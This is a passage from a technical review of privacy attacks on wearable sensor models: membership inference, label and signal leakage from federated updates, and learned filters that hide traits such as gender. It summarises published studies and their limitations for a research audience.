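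This explanation doesn't fit every result. SimCLR also showed only a modest gap between people on MotionSense, yet the attack found 9.9% of members' windows. That test had only three non-members, so the result could be largely due to chance, but the encoder may also have memorised some of its training data.

Researchers have found the same flaw in tests on language and image models. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" attacks that learn to tell members' data from non-members' data without ever querying a model. On eight published test datasets, the blind attacks beat the best reported attacks that used a model.

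In one of these datasets, the members were Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members were pages from 2023 or later. A classifier with no access to a model, using only which words appeared in the text, found 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate. The best attack with access to a model had found 43.2%. Das and colleagues conclude that results on such datasets show nothing about what the models leak.

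Making members and non-members look alike afterwards may not solve the problem. In one image dataset, the two groups were selected to be hard to tell apart on average, but unusual examples still revealed some members. The blind attack found 8.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best published attack. For wearables, this suggests that matching the groups by age and height would not be enough, because a few members with an unusual walk could account for every detection at a low false positive rate.

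Researchers could easily run a blind baseline for movement data by applying the same test to an encoder trained on entirely different people, or by training a classifier on the raw windows of members and non-members. If either separated the two groups as well as the original test did, the original score would not be evidence that the model had memorized its training data. Presotto, Chen, Zhao and their colleagues report no such baseline.

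A newer study of heart recordings, *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. The researchers trained four kinds of encoder on each of five public ECG collections. They combined up to 2,000 ten-second windows per person to judge whether that person was in the training data, and set the attack's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%.

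An attacker who could see the encoder's output found every member in two small collections for two of the four encoders. One of these collections has enough windows for at most about 20 day-long recordings. In the largest collection, which has nearly seven times as many windows, the same attack found 26% and 28% of members for those two encoders, and 15% and 6% for the others. Limiting the attacker to a single score per window did not always protect members. For one encoder, the attacker could still find 80% of the members in the smaller collection using only the score.

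All the non-members in Wang and colleagues' study came from other ECG collections, which used different equipment. The smaller collection was recorded at 1,000 readings a second, for example, and the largest at 128, although the researchers converted all the signals to a common rate. An attack could succeed by recognising traces of the equipment. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that learning which institution contributed data is itself a privacy risk. That is reasonable, but an attacker could find any visible traces of the equipment in a recording without using the encoder. The groups were also too small to check a 1% false positive rate, which requires at least 100 non-members.

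### Comparing models with and without the same person

The best way to rule out differences between people is to train some models with a person's data and others without it, then compare how the models respond to that data. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, using models that predict the next stretch of an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, or of household electricity readings.

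In each run, they drew 100 people at random and trained the target model on 20 of them. Another 20 served as non-members. For the strongest attacks, they trained 64 shadow models, each on a random half of these 40 people, so that every person was in some models' training data and not in others'. Let $s$ be the target model's error on one of the person's records. The attack compares how likely that error would be under each set of shadow models:

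$$\text{score} = \frac{p(s \mid \text{models trained with the record})}{p(s \mid \text{models trained without it})}$$

A score above 1 suggests that the record was in the target model's training data. An unusual brain signal affects both the numerator and the denominator of the score, so it is not enough on its own to make someone appear to be in the training data. Multiplying the scores of all of a person's records gives that person's score.

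On the EEG data, this attack found 7.4% of individual records at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When it combined all of each person's records, it found all 20 members in each of five runs, with no false positives. The target was the more accurate of two forecasting models. Against the other, the attack found at most 35% of people. On the electricity data, no attack found more than 73%.

These results provide stronger evidence than any of the movement studies that models can retain information about individuals. They also show how misleading results for single records can be, since an attack that misses more than nine in ten records can still identify every person. Johansson and colleagues got strong results with only a small share of a person's records.

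The attacks were much weaker when the attacker could not train shadow models on the people in question. The best attack under that condition found 42% of people in the EEG data and 13% in the electricity data. Leakage also fell as the number of people in the training data grew. Results from a model trained on 20 people may not hold for an encoder trained on millions of watch wearers, and the researchers list the small number of people as a limitation. Each run included only 20 non-members, so the absence of false alarms doesn't show that they would be rare in a large population.

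Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for movement data. Such a test would require training many encoders, which takes a lot of compute for the largest ones but is feasible for models the size of LIMU-BERT. The result would also matter for deletion, because researchers use membership tests to check whether a person's deleted data still affects a model.

### How many flagged people are really members

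Even a sound membership test can be nearly useless if few of the people tested are members. Let $p$ be the share of members among them. The share of flagged people who really are members, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a test finds 7% of members (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags 1% of non-members (the false positive rate), as Zhao and colleagues' attack did for windows on HHAR. If one person in 1,000 is a member, a group of 100,000 people contains 100 members. The test finds 7 of them and wrongly flags 999 other people, so only 0.7% of the flagged people are members. The precision depends heavily on how common members are:

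| Share of people who are members | Share of flagged people who are members |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

Zhao and colleagues report a precision of 87.5% for this attack, which matches the first row, where half of the windows tested come from members. That proportion might be realistic for an employer who knows that an employee joined one of two studies and wants to find out which, but not for somebody searching a customer database for people who took part in a Parkinson's study.

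Combining windows could greatly improve the odds. For example, an attacker with 100 windows from each person could flag anyone with at least five suspicious ones. If the errors were independent, this rule would find 84% of members and wrongly flag only 0.3% of non-members. With one member per 1,000 people, about 20% of those flagged would be members. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a non-member who walks like a member would trigger the test repeatedly. Measuring how often this happens would require testing many non-members.

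Jebreel and colleagues applied the precision formula to 13 well-known membership attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They called an attack reliable if at least 95% of the records it flagged were members when members made up 10% of the total. Only 16 combinations passed. One attack on an image dataset found 7.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but its precision fell from 98.7% when half the records were members to 89.0% when 10% were.

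They also required the target model to be accurate and not badly overfitted, and the attack to need only reasonable resources. No attack met all the conditions. They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice and doesn't justify training with differential privacy, which adds noise, if the noise makes a medical model less accurate.

Their conclusion may not hold for wearables. The attacks they reviewed mostly targeted single records, such as one photograph or one row of a table, while a watch produces thousands of windows per person. Johansson and colleagues' results show how much the extra windows can help an attacker. A precision of 95% is also a high standard, because an insurer might treat someone differently over a 44% chance that they took part in a heart disease study. A person wrongly flagged would have no easy way to prove that they were not in the study.

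## Experiments that recover activities and signals from federated updates

In federated learning, a server that receives an update from a watch may be able to infer which activities are in the wearer's recordings, or even reconstruct the sensor readings. Researchers have recovered activities from updates based on real wearable data, sometimes very accurately. Reconstructing the sensor readings is much harder, and most attempts have used images, electricity readings or tables of numbers.

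### How an update reveals activities

The last layer of an activity classifier adds an adjustable number, called a bias, to each activity's score. The update contains a gradient for each bias, and these gradients depend directly on the true labels. With the softmax formula, the cross-entropy loss for a window whose true activity is $y$ becomes

$$-\log p_y = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

If the score $z_i$ rises slightly, the first term grows at the rate $p_i$, and the second takes away 1 if $i$ is the true activity. Raising a bias raises the score by the same amount. For one window, the bias gradient is therefore $p_i - 1$ for the true activity and $p_i$ for every other activity. In a batch of $B$ windows, of which $n_i$ show activity $i$, the average is

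$$g_i = \bar p_i - \frac{n_i}{B}$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the model's average probability for that activity. Anyone who knows the gradient, the batch size and the average probability can calculate the count:

$$n_i = B\,(\bar p_i - g_i)$$

Suppose a batch has four windows with the labels A, A, A and B, and an untrained model considers three activities equally likely:

| Activity | Average prediction | True share of the batch | Bias gradient | Recovered count |
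|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.75 | −0.42 | 3 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1 |
| C | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

An activity's bias gradient is negative only when the activity makes up more of the batch than the model predicted, so a negative value proves that the activity is present. An activity can also be present when its gradient is positive, as activity B shows.

The server does not see the client's average predictions, so it has to estimate them. This is easy for an untrained model, which gives every activity a similar probability. Suppose a trained model's average predictions for the same batch are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The gradients are then −0.05, 0 and 0.05, and a server that assumed equal predictions would calculate counts of about 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1. The labels affect the gradients as much as before, but the server needs a better estimate of the predictions to recover the labels.

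### Tests on wearable data

In *Label Leakage in Federated Inertial-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bock, Hopp and colleagues (2025) tested five attacks that other researchers had developed for image classifiers. They used two public datasets. In WEAR, 18 people did 18 outdoor sports activities with motion sensors on all four limbs. In Wetlab, 22 people extracted DNA from onions and tomatoes in a laboratory while wearing one sensor on the dominant wrist. Their activities included cutting and peeling. Both datasets also have a "null" label for periods when the person was doing none of the listed activities.

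The researchers cut the recordings into one-second windows with 50% overlap and grouped the windows into batches of 100. They tested two small neural networks, DeepConvLSTM and TinyHAR. DeepConvLSTM has four convolutional layers, which detect short patterns, followed by two recurrent layers, which process the signal in order. TinyHAR is more compact and is designed for devices with little computing power.

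The attacker was an honest-but-curious server that knew the network and the number of windows in each update. In the main tests, it saw the gradients from a single training step on one person's data. The researchers tested each network before training and again after training it on data from everyone except that person.

Three of the attacks rely mainly on bias gradients. One of them, LLBG, repeatedly picks the activity with the lowest gradient, adds it to a list and raises its gradient by $1/B$, until the list has as many labels as the batch. In the four-window example, this returns three "A" labels and one "B" label. EBI follows the same procedure but estimates the size of each step from the gradients, and iLRG solves a set of linear equations. The other two attacks, LLG and LLG*, use the gradients of the last layer's weights.

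Bock and colleagues measured the share of each activity's windows that an attack counted correctly, then averaged the shares over all activities. Because null windows are so common, an attacker who labelled every WEAR window "null" could look fairly accurate overall, but would score only about 5% on this measure. The table shows this average for the three bias-based attacks and both networks.

| Order of windows | WEAR, untrained | WEAR, trained | Wetlab, untrained | Wetlab, trained |
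|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time order | 99% | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| Shuffled | 49% | 71% | 38% | 47% |
| Equal numbers of each activity | 70% | 71% | 68% | 66% |

The paper's abstract reports accuracies well above 90% on both datasets, even for trained models. The class-averaged results in the text support this for trained models only on WEAR, where EBI and LLBG stayed above 90% when windows were in time order. The average of 81% implies that iLRG scored about 62% or less there.

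Averages also understate how much the best attack can recover. On shuffled WEAR batches from an untrained model, iLRG scored about 97%, so the other two attacks, EBI and LLBG, must have averaged about 24%. Rare activities probably explain the gap. An untrained model gives each of WEAR's 19 labels a probability of about 5%, so an activity with two windows in a batch of 100 has a positive gradient. A method that looks for low gradients can easily miss it. A trained model gives absent activities much lower probabilities, which makes small counts easier to detect. EBI and LLBG reached about 70% on shuffled WEAR batches once the model was trained.

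The weight-based attacks did much worse, scoring between 14% and 31% in every setting but one. A weight gradient is the error for an activity multiplied by the last layer's input features. If some features are negative, as they can be after DeepConvLSTM's recurrent layers, the sum of these gradients no longer reliably shows which activities are present. The exception was trained models on WEAR in time order, where the average was 40%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between people, so some wearers were evidently much more exposed than others.

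### Why a short recording of one activity is most exposed

A batch of 100 overlapping one-second windows in time order covers only about 50 seconds, so it often contains a single activity. In that case, the activity's bias gradient is negative, and the bias gradients of all other activities are zero or higher. EBI sets its step size to the total of the negative gradients divided by the batch size, $B$. It therefore takes exactly $B$ steps to bring the one negative gradient up to zero, and assigns all $B$ windows to the right activity. This works for both trained and untrained models, unless the model already gives the correct activity a probability of 1 for every window, which makes the gradient zero.

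EBI does worse on mixed batches. In the four-window example, it would return A four times and miss B. Bock and colleagues think WEAR leaked more than Wetlab because its participants switched activities less often, which left more batches with only one label.

A watch that sends an update after every short workout could therefore reveal the workout almost as clearly as uploading its label would. The update's arrival time may also reveal to the server roughly when the wearer exercised. Bock and colleagues recommend that devices wait until they have collected a variety of activities and then shuffle the windows. This would help less for someone who sits most of the day and so has little variety to collect. Batches forced to contain equal numbers of each activity usually leaked more than shuffled ones.

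Bock and colleagues also simulated federated averaging, with several training steps per update, by splitting the client's data into smaller batches. On untrained models, the bias-based attacks other than iLRG worked about as well as they did on single-step updates. On trained models, EBI and LLBG lost more accuracy, while iLRG sometimes improved. Using 500 windows instead of 100 reduced leakage most for data in time order, probably because a longer recording contains more activities. The researchers concluded that single-step and multi-step updates pose similar risks.

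These attacks require the client to train the model on activity labels. If the client instead pretrains an encoder on unlabelled recordings, there are no labels to recover, although the update still depends on the signal.

### Clipping and noise

A client can alter its gradients before sending them. Bock and colleagues tried this only on the last layer's gradients, which these attacks use. They tried clipping, which limited the gradients' total length to 0.1, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

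Clipping alone gave little protection. It multiplies all the gradients by the same number, so their signs and proportions stay the same, and EBI uses only those. Noise alone reduced the accuracy of the counts, but EBI and LLBG still scored above 70% on untrained models and above 60% on trained ones when the windows were in time order. In a batch of 100, each window changes a bias gradient by only 0.01, so the noise is typically as large as the effect of ten windows. Noise of that size can hide a few seconds of an unusual activity, but not an activity that fills the whole batch.

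Combining clipping and noise was a much better defense, because clipping shrinks even the largest gradient to about the size of the noise. The attacks then recovered far fewer of the correct counts on batches in time order. But they still identified whether activities were present or absent with more than 50% accuracy, and iLRG reached up to 80% on Wetlab. Bock and colleagues conclude that a server could often still detect which activities a batch contained.

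The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure also counts correct reports that an activity is absent. If a batch contained only one of nine activities, an attacker who reported none would score 89%. The tests also used single updates, so they don't show how much a server could learn by averaging out the noise over many rounds. The researchers did not calculate an epsilon for this noise, so the results don't measure the protection that a formal differential-privacy guarantee would give.

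In additional experiments, clipping and noise in the last layer did not reduce the accuracy of trained models. Bock and colleagues also suggest training models without bias terms, which would leave an attacker with the less effective weight-based methods. They warn that developers often give rare classes extra weight in the loss to help models learn them, which increases these classes' influence on the gradient and may make them easier for an attacker to detect. A rare class could be the most sensitive one, such as a symptom of a disease.

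In all these tests, the server saw each person's update separately. Bock and colleagues did not test combining many clients' updates before the server sees them, as secure aggregation does.

### How an update can contain the signal itself

Under certain conditions, a server can recover an input exactly by dividing one gradient by another. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every input value. Suppose the first layer of a network is of this kind and uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. One neuron calculates

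$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of sensor readings in the window, $w$ is the neuron's weights and $b$ is its bias. Let $\delta$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. If the neuron is active, meaning that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

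Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the input $x$, provided $\delta$ is not zero. For example, if three readings are 0.2, −0.5 and 1.0, and $\delta$ is 0.4, the weight gradients are 0.08, −0.20 and 0.40 and the bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by 0.4 returns the original readings. The same division would return all 1,500 numbers in a five-second Pixel Watch window.

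With a batch, the gradients add up before the server sees them. The division then returns a blend of the windows that activated the neuron:

$$\frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b} = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\delta_j}{\sum_k \delta_k}$$

If two windows have $\delta$ values of 0.3 and 0.1, the server gets three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second. If the values are 0.3 and −0.1, it gets one and a half times the first minus half of the second, a combination that may resemble neither window. The server doesn't have the proportions, so it can't simply undo the mixing.

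However, each neuron may respond to a different set of windows, and an attacker can combine the blends from many neurons. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks in which an honest-but-curious server separates batches of up to 200 examples, as long as the batch has fewer examples than each example has numbers. Ordinary tables rarely meet this condition, but 100 Pixel Watch windows with 1,500 numbers each would.

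The network's structure may protect wearers more. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the window, so its gradient sums contributions from the whole window. Even with a single example, dividing the gradients returns a blend of many short stretches of signal. Dividing the gradients of a later fully connected layer returns the features that enter that layer, not the sensor readings. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) notes that exact methods become much less effective with convolutional layers, large inputs and several training examples, and proposes algorithms that partly overcome these limits.

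### Reconstructing time series

When division doesn't work, an attacker can search for an input that would have produced the same gradient. The server starts with made-up data $\tilde x$ and labels $\tilde y$, calculates their gradient, and adjusts them to bring that gradient closer to the one it received, $g$:

$$\min_{\tilde x,\,\tilde y}\; D\big(\nabla_w L(\tilde x,\tilde y),\, g\big) + \lambda R(\tilde x)$$

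Here $D$ measures the difference between the two gradients, and $R$ penalises implausible data. The search can end at the wrong answer because many inputs may produce similar gradients.

*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to models that forecast electricity use and air quality, but did not test it on wearable data. In a typical example, the model used one day of electricity readings to predict the next day's, and the attacker tried to reconstruct both days. The attacker was the server, which followed the normal procedure and received the gradient from a single training step. It also had similar data, which it used to train a second model to estimate a plausible range for each reading.

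The results depended heavily on the network. The error measure ranges from 0, for a perfect reconstruction, to 2. With one example per update and a simple fully connected network, the error for the past readings was below 0.00001 on every dataset. With a more complex convolutional network, it ranged from about 0.1 on one electricity dataset to 0.5 on air quality.

Larger batches made reconstruction less accurate. Without the extra assumptions about plausible data, the error on one electricity dataset rose from 0.08 with one example to 0.47 with two and 0.55 with four. On London smart-meter data, it rose from 0.21 to 0.28 and then 0.78. A batch of four is still much smaller than the 100 windows in the activity tests.

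Meijer and colleagues recovered some of this accuracy by favouring reconstructions that repeated daily, followed a steady trend and stayed within the estimated ranges. On the first electricity dataset, this lowered the error for batches of four from 0.52 to 0.12. But penalising sudden jumps, which helps with images, made the reconstructed electricity readings worse. Walking repeats about once a second, so an attacker might similarly favour gait reconstructions that repeat at that rate. Some of the improvement would then come from what the attacker already knows about walking, not from the wearer's update.

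Recurrent networks resisted the attack best. When a forecasting model consisted entirely of gated recurrent units, a common type of recurrent layer, the attack recovered the general trend but not the details. The researchers suggest that such layers discard information as they process a sequence, so different inputs can lead to the same internal state. DeepConvLSTM also contains recurrent layers, but a test is needed to show whether it resists the attack equally well.

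Noise partly protected even the simple fully connected network, raising the error of TS-Inverse from nearly zero to 0.59. However, an older attack trained on noisy gradients had an error of 0.22, so a defence that works against one attack may not work against another.

For a batch of one, Meijer and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the values the model is trained to predict. The server can find the difference between the prediction and the true values from the last layer's bias gradient. It can then divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get the layer's input, and use that input to calculate the prediction and then the true values. This could matter for encoders trained to fill in hidden sensor readings, since the true values are then part of the wearer's recording. Such encoders normally train on much larger batches, and the paper reports no tests on them.

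In *How to Recover Long Audio Sequences Through Gradient Inversion Attack*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2025) reconstructed speech from gradients by dividing its spectrogram into segments. Their work suggests that length alone doesn't necessarily protect a signal, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on movement data.

### An attack on smartphone activity data

Diana and colleagues tested an attack on activity-recognition data. The attacker is a malicious server that changes the weights of the model it sends to the client, so that each neuron in the first layer responds to records above a different threshold. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons then leaves only the contribution of records between their two thresholds. If only one record lies there, the server can recover it exactly by division.

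The new method's main advance is that it lets the server check whether it has isolated a single record. An attacker might be able to judge a recovered photograph by eye, but a blend of two tables of numbers can look plausible, as could a blend of two accelerometer traces. The server instead compares gradients from successive rounds and uses linear algebra to determine whether a gap between thresholds contains one record or several. On US census data, the method recovered all 2,048 of a client's records in 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth.

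The activity data, often called UCI HAR, came from 30 people carrying smartphones and covered six activities. Each record contained 561 features that other researchers had calculated from the motion signals, so the attack recovered these features instead of raw acceleration. It did not recover the complete dataset, and Diana and colleagues attribute the missing data to rounding errors. The recovered features could still reveal a good deal about how a person moves.

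The attack also worked on small colour images with 3,072 numbers each, so a window of watch data would not necessarily be too large for it. Its other requirements are more restrictive. All the tests used a fully connected network, whereas many activity-recognition networks start with convolutional layers. The client had to accept altered weights without checking them, and in the main tests it calculated one gradient over all its data.

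Several local training steps made the attack less successful but didn't stop it. In tests on census data, the client held 1,024 records and the server had 30 rounds. After one pass through the data per round in batches of 512, the server recovered about 804 records correctly, along with 182 false ones. After five passes per round in batches of 128, it recovered about 259 correctly, along with 27 false ones.

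### What happens when the assumptions are relaxed

Many early demonstrations gave the attacker favourable conditions, such as one example per update, a simple or untrained network, and a single training step. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested how much these conditions matter for images. Gradient matching reconstructed images less well with larger batches, larger images, more complex networks and trained models. An attack on a single image in a 50-layer network did worse than an attack on 64 images in an 18-layer version of it.

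Several local training steps also helped to protect the images. Guo and colleagues compared the reconstructed images with the originals using a similarity score, where 1 means identical. When the server treated the combined update as a single step, the score was between 0.13 and 0.23. When it knew exactly how the client had trained and could imitate the process, the score rose to between 0.30 and 0.53, which the researchers still consider unsatisfactory for an attacker. A company that runs a federated system usually sets the training procedure, so its position may be closer to the second case.

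Batches with repeated labels were harder to reconstruct. In one test with four images, the similarity score fell from 0.74 when all the labels differed to 0.41 when they were all the same. Images with the same label produce similar gradients, which makes them difficult to tell apart. Activity labels, by contrast, are easier to recover when they repeat, so fifty seconds of continuous running may reveal the label almost perfectly while making the individual windows harder to separate.

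Valadi, Beerens and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about more recent image models in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). They assumed an honest-but-curious server and gave it one image per update, a single training step and the correct label. Of five standard models, only one allowed a partly recognisable reconstruction, and adding a second image to the batch turned the result almost entirely into noise.

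A failed attack could mean that the search got stuck, so Valadi and colleagues also started some searches from a noisy copy of the true image. For the resistant models, the final reconstruction was only about as good as that starting point. This suggests that the gradients added little information the attack could use, although a different method might extract more.

These results offer limited reassurance about watches. Valadi and colleagues found that some older and smaller networks remained vulnerable, including one that trained on batches of 16 small images. They warn that their conclusions do not cover common medical-imaging systems, which often use small networks and low-resolution images, and they do not settle whether the conclusions hold for other types of data. Watches also need small networks, and a window of watch data contains about half as many numbers as the small images in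 these tests. The researchers also excluded attackers who have learned from similar data, as a company with its own recordings could.

Malicious servers can get around some of these obstacles. In Guo and colleagues' tests, one attack that added a specially designed layer recovered 60 or 61 of 64 images from a single batch. They consider such attacks impractical because a client could notice the change. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical check that clients can run on a model's weights before training, and reports that it can flag even subtle alterations. Newer attacks are designed to avoid obvious changes. *ARES* (2026) targets large batches without altering the network's structure, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage that builds up over several rounds as another active area of research.

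Detection depends on who controls the client. A hospital in a research project can inspect the model it receives. A watch normally runs software from the company that also operates the server, so the wearer would have to rely on that company to check for its own misconduct. The check could still help if an outsider broke into the server but could not change the software on the watches.

Uncertainty about these attacks has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tables of patient information, so neither the image studies nor the wearable experiments could have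 settled whether such reconstruction was possible.

### Has anyone reconstructed raw wearable signals?

Nobody appears to have published a reconstruction of raw wearable signals from federated updates under realistic conditions. Bock and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not yet examined input reconstruction for activity recognition. The closest later test is Diana and colleagues' attack on smartphone features, which needed a malicious server and a fully connected network.

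A realistic test would use one person per client, raw windows, a network that companies might install on a watch, and several training steps before each update. It would also need to separate what the attacker learned from the update from what they could have guessed without it. This matters because in one of the attacks Guo and colleagues tested, an image generator still produced images of the right kind after they replaced the real gradients with random noise, since the attacker had given it the correct labels.

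A server that recovers the label "walking" could easily generate a convincing walking signal without learning anything about how the wearer walks. Researchers could check for this by comparing each reconstruction with the wearer's real recording and with other people's recordings of the same activity. If the reconstruction were no closer to the wearer's recording than to the others, the update would have revealed the activity but not the wearer's gait.

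## Trials of filtering sensor data before it is released

A phone or watch can alter its sensor readings before any app or company receives them. A learned filter is trained to change the readings so that software can still recognise the activity but can no longer infer a chosen private fact, such as the wearer's gender. Several filters do this well against existing software, but an attacker who trains new software on the filtered readings can recover much of the private information.

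### How a learned filter works

Typical filters for motion data apply adversarial training to the signal itself. The filter turns a window of readings into an altered window of the same size, so that existing apps can use it, while a second network tries to recover the private fact and a third tries to recognise the activity. In *DYSAN* (Boutet, Frindel and colleagues, 2020), training adjusts the filter to reduce a weighted total of three terms:

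$$J = \alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - E_S\right) + \lambda E_Y + \beta D, \qquad \alpha+\lambda+\beta = 1$$

$E_S$ is the second network's error rate on gender, averaged over men and women. The first term is zero when this network is wrong half the time, as it would be by guessing. The filter should aim for 50% accuracy, not 0%, because an attacker who is always wrong could simply reverse every answer. $E_Y$ is the third network's error rate on activities. $D$ is the average change to each reading, and limiting it keeps the signal usable for other purposes, such as counting steps.

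Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the private and useful networks have error rates of 2% and 5% on raw data. Releasing the raw data gives a total of 0.255. A filter that raises the two error rates to 43% and 8%, with an average change of 0.2, lowers the total to 0.099. Sending a blank signal would hide gender completely, but with four equally common activities, the useful network's error rate, $E_Y$, would be 75%. If the average change were 0.8, the total would be 0.385, which is worse than releasing the raw data.

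The filter first learns to reduce $J$ while the other two networks stay fixed. Those two then learn from the newly filtered data, and the process repeats until neither the filter nor the other two networks improve much.

### From the first motion filters to DySan

Boutet and colleagues describe how this method developed. In 2018, Malekzadeh and colleagues trained one network to recognise gender and activity in raw data, then trained a filter against it once. In 2019, other researchers introduced alternating training in a system called Olympus. A later filter by Malekzadeh and colleagues added a limit on distortion. DySan trains 36 filters with different weights, and the phone keeps switching to the one that best suits the wearer's current data.

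Boutet and colleagues trained DySan on MotionSense, in which 24 people carried an iPhone in a front pocket. They also tested it on people from a second dataset, MobiAct. Filtering cut the accuracy of gender inference from 98% to 57%, but the accuracy of activity recognition fell only from 95% to 92%. They tried eight types of classifier on the filtered data, and none inferred gender with more than 61% accuracy. Their accuracy on activity ranged from 78% to 92%.

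Filtering reduced the accuracy of activity recognition more under realistic conditions, where the phone must use its own small classifier to work out what the wearer is doing before it can choose a filter. On MotionSense, accuracy was then 75%, compared with 92% when the researchers supplied the true activities. DySan's filtered signal gave a step count within 7% of the original, whereas Olympus inflated the count by 64%. But DySan also raised the signal's standard deviation by 63%, so it might distort finer measurements of how someone walks.

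A filter can also work well on average but fail to protect some people. When every MobiAct participant used the same filter, a classifier could still infer gender with 80% accuracy for 60% of them. Switching filters brought the accuracy much closer to 50% for most people.

Later tests did not always confirm earlier results. Malekzadeh and colleagues reported that their 2018 filter reduced the accuracy of gender inference to 64%. When Boutet and colleagues rebuilt it with a slightly different network, the accuracy was 96%, so the filter hid almost none of the gender information. They then applied the original filter, trained on MotionSense, to data from the people in MobiAct. The filter hid gender, which was inferred with 56% accuracy, but activities were recognized with only 43% accuracy.

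### Filters that users can adjust

People disagree about what is private, and most of these filters need retraining whenever a user changes what they want hidden. *PrivDiffuser* (2024) avoids this retraining by using a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise. It reports small improvements over earlier filters, reducing the loss of usefulness by at most 1.81% and the loss of privacy by at most 3.42%.

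*Dynamic User-controllable Privacy-preserving Few-shot Sensing Framework* (Chathoth, Yu and Lee, 2025) presents PrivCLIP, a system that lets users sort activities into a white list that apps may recognise, a black list that must stay hidden, and a grey list of harmless substitutes. PrivCLIP matches each window of data to written descriptions of activities. If the best match is on the black list, the system finds the most similar activity on the grey list, generates artificial sensor readings for it, and sends those instead. It needs only a few labelled examples of each sensitive activity; the main tests used 64.

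The researchers tested PrivCLIP on gestures by car assembly workers (Skoda), household activities (Opportunity) and a set of hand gestures. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for an ordinary activity classifier before and after filtering.

| Dataset | People | Hidden activities, before | Hidden activities, after | Kept activities, before | Kept activities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
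| Skoda | 1 | 97.6 | 0.2 | 98.3 | 96.1 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 88.8 | 1.0 | 94.6 | 82.9 |
| Hand gestures | 2 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 93.7 | 74.6 |

The classifier almost never recognised a hidden activity, but on the hand gestures its score for activities the user wanted to keep also fell by 19 points. The three datasets together include only seven people, so the results are weak evidence of how PrivCLIP would perform for other people. The substitution also puts false activity into the record, which could mislead a doctor who later relies on it.

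*CFD-HAR* (Gn, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets users hide personal attributes instead of activities. The system tries to split its internal description of each window of sensor data into one part about the activity and another about the person. Users choose how strongly to filter out each of four attributes (height, weight, age and gender). Hiding all four lowered the activity score from 0.94 to 0.77 and the identity score from 0.79 to 0.11.

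Hiding gender alone reduced the activity score to 0.84 and the identity score to 0.24, while hiding height alone gave 0.93 and 0.33. Oddly, the identity score was higher with both weight and gender hidden (0.31) than with only weight hidden (0.21) or only gender hidden (0.24), which suggests that chance affects these figures. The test identified people by combining predictions of the four attributes, and a program that matched walking patterns directly might identify them much better.

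### Testing a filter against a new attacker

An attacker who knows that a filter is in use can train a new classifier to infer what the filter was meant to hide. If the filter comes with an app, the attacker can install the app, run recordings from volunteers of known gender through it, and train a network to infer gender from the output. A low score for an existing classifier may therefore mean only that it was not trained on data altered in this way.

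Hajihassani, Ardakanian and Khazaei (2020), in *Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge*, tested three filters in this way on MotionSense. Their own filter does not train against an opponent. It converts a window into a short list of numbers $z$, guesses the wearer's gender and activity, and moves the list from the average for one gender to the average for the other:

$$\hat z = z - \bar z_{\text{activity, guessed gender}} + \bar z_{\text{activity, other gender}}$$

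A decoder then turns $\hat z$ back into sensor readings. This reduced the existing classifier's accuracy on gender from 93.4% to 17.8% and hardly changed activity recognition. But an attacker who reversed each of the classifier's gender predictions would be right 82.2% of the time.

The attacker in the main test trained a new classifier on a fifth of the filtered training data, labelled with the true genders. Averaged over 20 runs, this classifier was right 98.8% of the time, so gender was easier to recognise after filtering than before. The filter added no information about the wearers, but it learns to separate men from women before it swaps them, which may have made the existing information easier to find. One of Malekzadeh and colleagues' adversarially trained filters did little better, with the attacker's classifier right 93.7% of the time.

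Making the swap at random for about half of the windows reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 77.2%. This is real protection for a single window, but a watch sends thousands of them. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 11 separate windows, which cover less than half a minute of walking, would be right about 98% of the time. The gain may be smaller in practice.

The same 24 people appear in the training and test data, which favours the attacker because the new classifier could have inferred gender by recognising individuals from the training data. Hajihassani and colleagues also ran tests on MobiAct, with different people in the two sets, and random swapping again gave the best protection of the three methods.

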